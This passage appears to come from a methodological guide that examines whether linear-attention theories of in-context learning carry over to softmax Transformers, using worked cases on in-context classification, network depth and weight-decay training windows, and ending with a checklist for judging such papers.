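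When a claim is about the mechanism, attention weights are the easiest part to compare. A stronger test is to change an internal vector in each model and check whether both respond in the same way.

### A worked case: in-context classification

Rysmakhanov and colleagues carried out several of these steps in October 2026. Each of their prompts has a hidden direction $w$ of length 1, and an input $x$ has label 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta w^\top x})$. A larger $\beta$ makes the labels less random. The true logit of the query is $\beta G$, where $G=w^\top x_q$ is standard normal. For linear attention, the theory predicts the whole distribution of the model's logit:

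$$R=a_1C\,G+\sqrt V\,Z,\qquad V=\frac{a_2}{2\alpha}+(a_2-a_1^2)\,C^2 .$$

Here $Z$ is standard normal noise, $C$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the number of examples in the test prompt divided by the dimension $d$. $a_1$ and $a_2$ summarise the trained weights. In the theory, they are calculated from the training conditions, including $\tau=n/d^2$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. The first term of $V$ is noise from the limited number of examples in the test prompt, and the second is noise from the limited number of training prompts.

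This prediction is precise enough to be proved wrong. For $\beta=1$, $C$ is 0.21. With $\alpha=4$ (256 examples in 64 dimensions) and unlimited training prompts, $a_2=a_1^2$, so the noise has a standard deviation of $0.35a_1$ and the signal $0.21a_1$. The noise should be 1.7 times as large as the signal, whatever the value of $a_1$.

Simulations of the relaxed model in 32 and 64 dimensions agreed closely with the theory. They also confirmed that, without regularisation, the fit has no finite solution when $\tau$ is below a predicted boundary. This boundary is 2 for purely random labels, or about 8,200 training prompts in 64 dimensions, and rises as the labels become more predictable. Rysmakhanov and colleagues then trained the full query, key and value matrices of a linear attention layer. The layer's logits followed the predicted distribution, with small deviations in the tails when $\alpha$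 and $\tau$ were small.

In all four settings tested, the logits from softmax attention varied less than the linear theory predicted and less than the true logits, whose standard deviation was 4. Longer prompts widened their distribution and brought it closer to that of the true logits, but more training prompts narrowed it.

The ranking of the two models also depended on the amount of training data. With $\beta=4$, softmax attention had a lower cross-entropy than the linear theory at $\tau=5$ (5,120 prompts), but a higher one at $\tau=20$ (20,480 prompts). A study that tested only one of these settings could have reported either model as better, depending on which it used. The ranking may have changed because the linear model's logits are noisier when training prompts are scarce, and smaller logits are then safer.

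These runs do not show that softmax caused the lower variance, because other things changed at the same time.

| | Fully trained linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 16 | 32 |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 4 |
| Regularisation | Penalty of $10^{-6}$ on the weights | AdamW with weight decay of 0.1, early stopping |

Weight decay and early stopping both keep weights small, which can shrink the logits whatever kind of attention the model uses. Rysmakhanov and colleagues describe the softmax runs as preliminary and use the linear theory only as a reference for them. The missing control is a fully trained linear layer with the settings in the right-hand column. If its logits also vary too little, the training procedure is the more likely cause.

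### Restoring softmax alone: the study of depth

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* made a cleaner comparison between two networks that can each pass only $M$ numbers between tokens, one spreading them over $M$ layers and the other using a single layer. Its theory predicts no benefit from depth in linear regression with Gaussian rules. Depth should help when the rule is one of 256 leaves of a binary tree, because each branch determines which coordinate is worth measuring next. A deep network can choose each measurement after seeing the last one, while a one-layer network has to choose them all at once. At the noise level in the study, deep networks should outperform one-layer networks once $M$ exceeds about 2.8.

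Trained networks with a specially designed linear attention layer behaved this way. The study then switched to standard linear self-attention, and finally replaced that with softmax attention while leaving the heads, feed-forward layers and optimiser settings unchanged. The losses were higher than in the main experiments, possibly because these runs lasted 4,000 steps instead of 40,000, but the deep and shallow models still separated at about the predicted point. Softmax was the only major component left to restore, because the deep models already had LayerNorm and GELU layers.

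Two checks are missing for softmax attention. The study tested it only on tree-like rules, so depth might also help softmax networks on Gaussian rules, where the theory predicts no benefit. The study also tested the mechanism only in linear attention, so softmax networks may benefit from depth for another reason. That test replaced the network's own keys, from a chosen layer onwards, with keys from a prompt with a different rule. The loss rose most when the replacement began early and the other rule was on a distant branch, as it should if early measurements steer later ones.

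### Arguing instead of measuring: critical training windows

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, defends a simplified theory mainly by argument. In the paper's task, the network receives a key and two symbols, each standing for a fixed permutation of the 16 keys, and has to apply both permutations to the key. It trains on 45 of the 64 symbol pairs and is tested on the rest. Weight decay between steps 5,000 and 10,000 gave an accuracy of 0.93 on new pairs. The same weight decay in the first 5,000 steps gave 0.15, no better than training without weight decay. The networks had softmax, normalisation and GELU layers, so this result already comes from the full architecture.

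The explanation comes from a relaxed model without softmax or feed-forward layers. Its output is the sum of a lookup table for each symbol pair and a shared rule built from a product of two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The lookup table learns at a rate that does not depend on $\gamma$, the scale of the initial weights. The shared rule learns at a rate proportional to $\gamma^2$, because the gradient of each matrix contains the other matrix. Weight decay should therefore work after the network has memorised the training pairs but before it has learned the rule.

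Ali argues that the $\gamma^2$ scaling survives the omissions because it follows from the product of matrices, but did not measure the exponent. Even without softmax, the argument has a weakness because $W_2$ represents a merged query and key matrix. If the two are separate and both start at scale $\gamma$, their product is of order $\gamma^2$, and the same calculation gives a rate proportional to $\gamma^4$. Between $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=1.1$, both of which Ali used, the rates would differ by a factor of 4.8 under $\gamma^2$ scaling and 23 under $\gamma^4$ scaling. Measuring how fast the rule develops at several values of $\gamma$ could show which scaling holds.

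The claimed numerical agreement also relies on a closing time that doesn't match the theory. Ali predicts that the window opens after 200–500 steps and closes after 12,000–15,000, close to what the experiments found. But in the theory, the closing time is $1/(c\gamma^2)$ times the opening time. With Ali's values of $c=1/64$ and $\gamma=0.8$, this factor is 100, so the window should close after 20,000–50,000 steps, at or after the end of the 20,000-step run.

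According to the theory, weight decay has no effect after the window, but applying it in the last 5,000 steps gave an accuracy of 0.735 (the paper's introduction gives 0.15 for the same condition). A window that extends past the end of the run would fit the 0.735 better, but it would not explain why weight decay works less well late in training than in the middle.

### Common failures

Many comparisons show only that two curves have the same shape. An error that falls as $1/L$ with prompt length $L$ looks much like one that falls as $1/\sqrt L$, but quadrupling $L$ divides the first by 4 and the second by 2. Lu and colleagues write that insights from their linear theory transfer to softmax Transformers, but their softmax experiments support only the theory's scaling rule. Boursier and Boyer avoid the problem by plotting the distance between the two models' outputs, gradients and trained weights.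 Comparing this distance with the distance between two runs of the same model helps show whether it is small.

Tuning each model separately can create agreement or hide it. If an experimenter adjusts each model's regularisation and stopping time until it resembles the theory, the resemblance is no longer evidence for the theory. Identical settings can also be unfair, since Letey and colleagues found that softmax attention worked better with smaller batches. It is better to search the same range of settings for every model and choose by the loss on separate validation prompts. Letey and colleagues instead report the lowest test loss reached during each run, which makes every model look better than it is, especially those whose loss fluctuates most.

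The last common failure is to test only on the data that the theory assumes. Ali did test other tasks, and reported that the effect disappeared. In modular addition, the network reached 95% accuracy on new sums after about 700 steps with constant weight decay, and after about 3,500 with weight decay limited to a window of training. On SCAN, which tests understanding of new combinations of commands, no schedule produced a single fully correct answer. Ali concludes that the effect requires a task on which the network can reach both a memorised and a general solution. Ali proposed this condition after seeing the results, so it needs a test on a new task.

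### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Does the theory predict a number, and how large an error would count against it?
2. Does the relaxed model match the theory at the sizes tested?
3. Does the prediction survive when all the relaxed model's weights are trained?
4. Which components did the authors restore, and did anything else change at the same time?
5. Did they restore components together as well as separately?
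6. Did every model get the same search over training settings?
7. Did any test break the theory's assumptions about the data?
8. If the claim is about a mechanism, did they test that mechanism in the full architecture?
9. Do the paper's formulas, with its own constants, give the predictions it reports?
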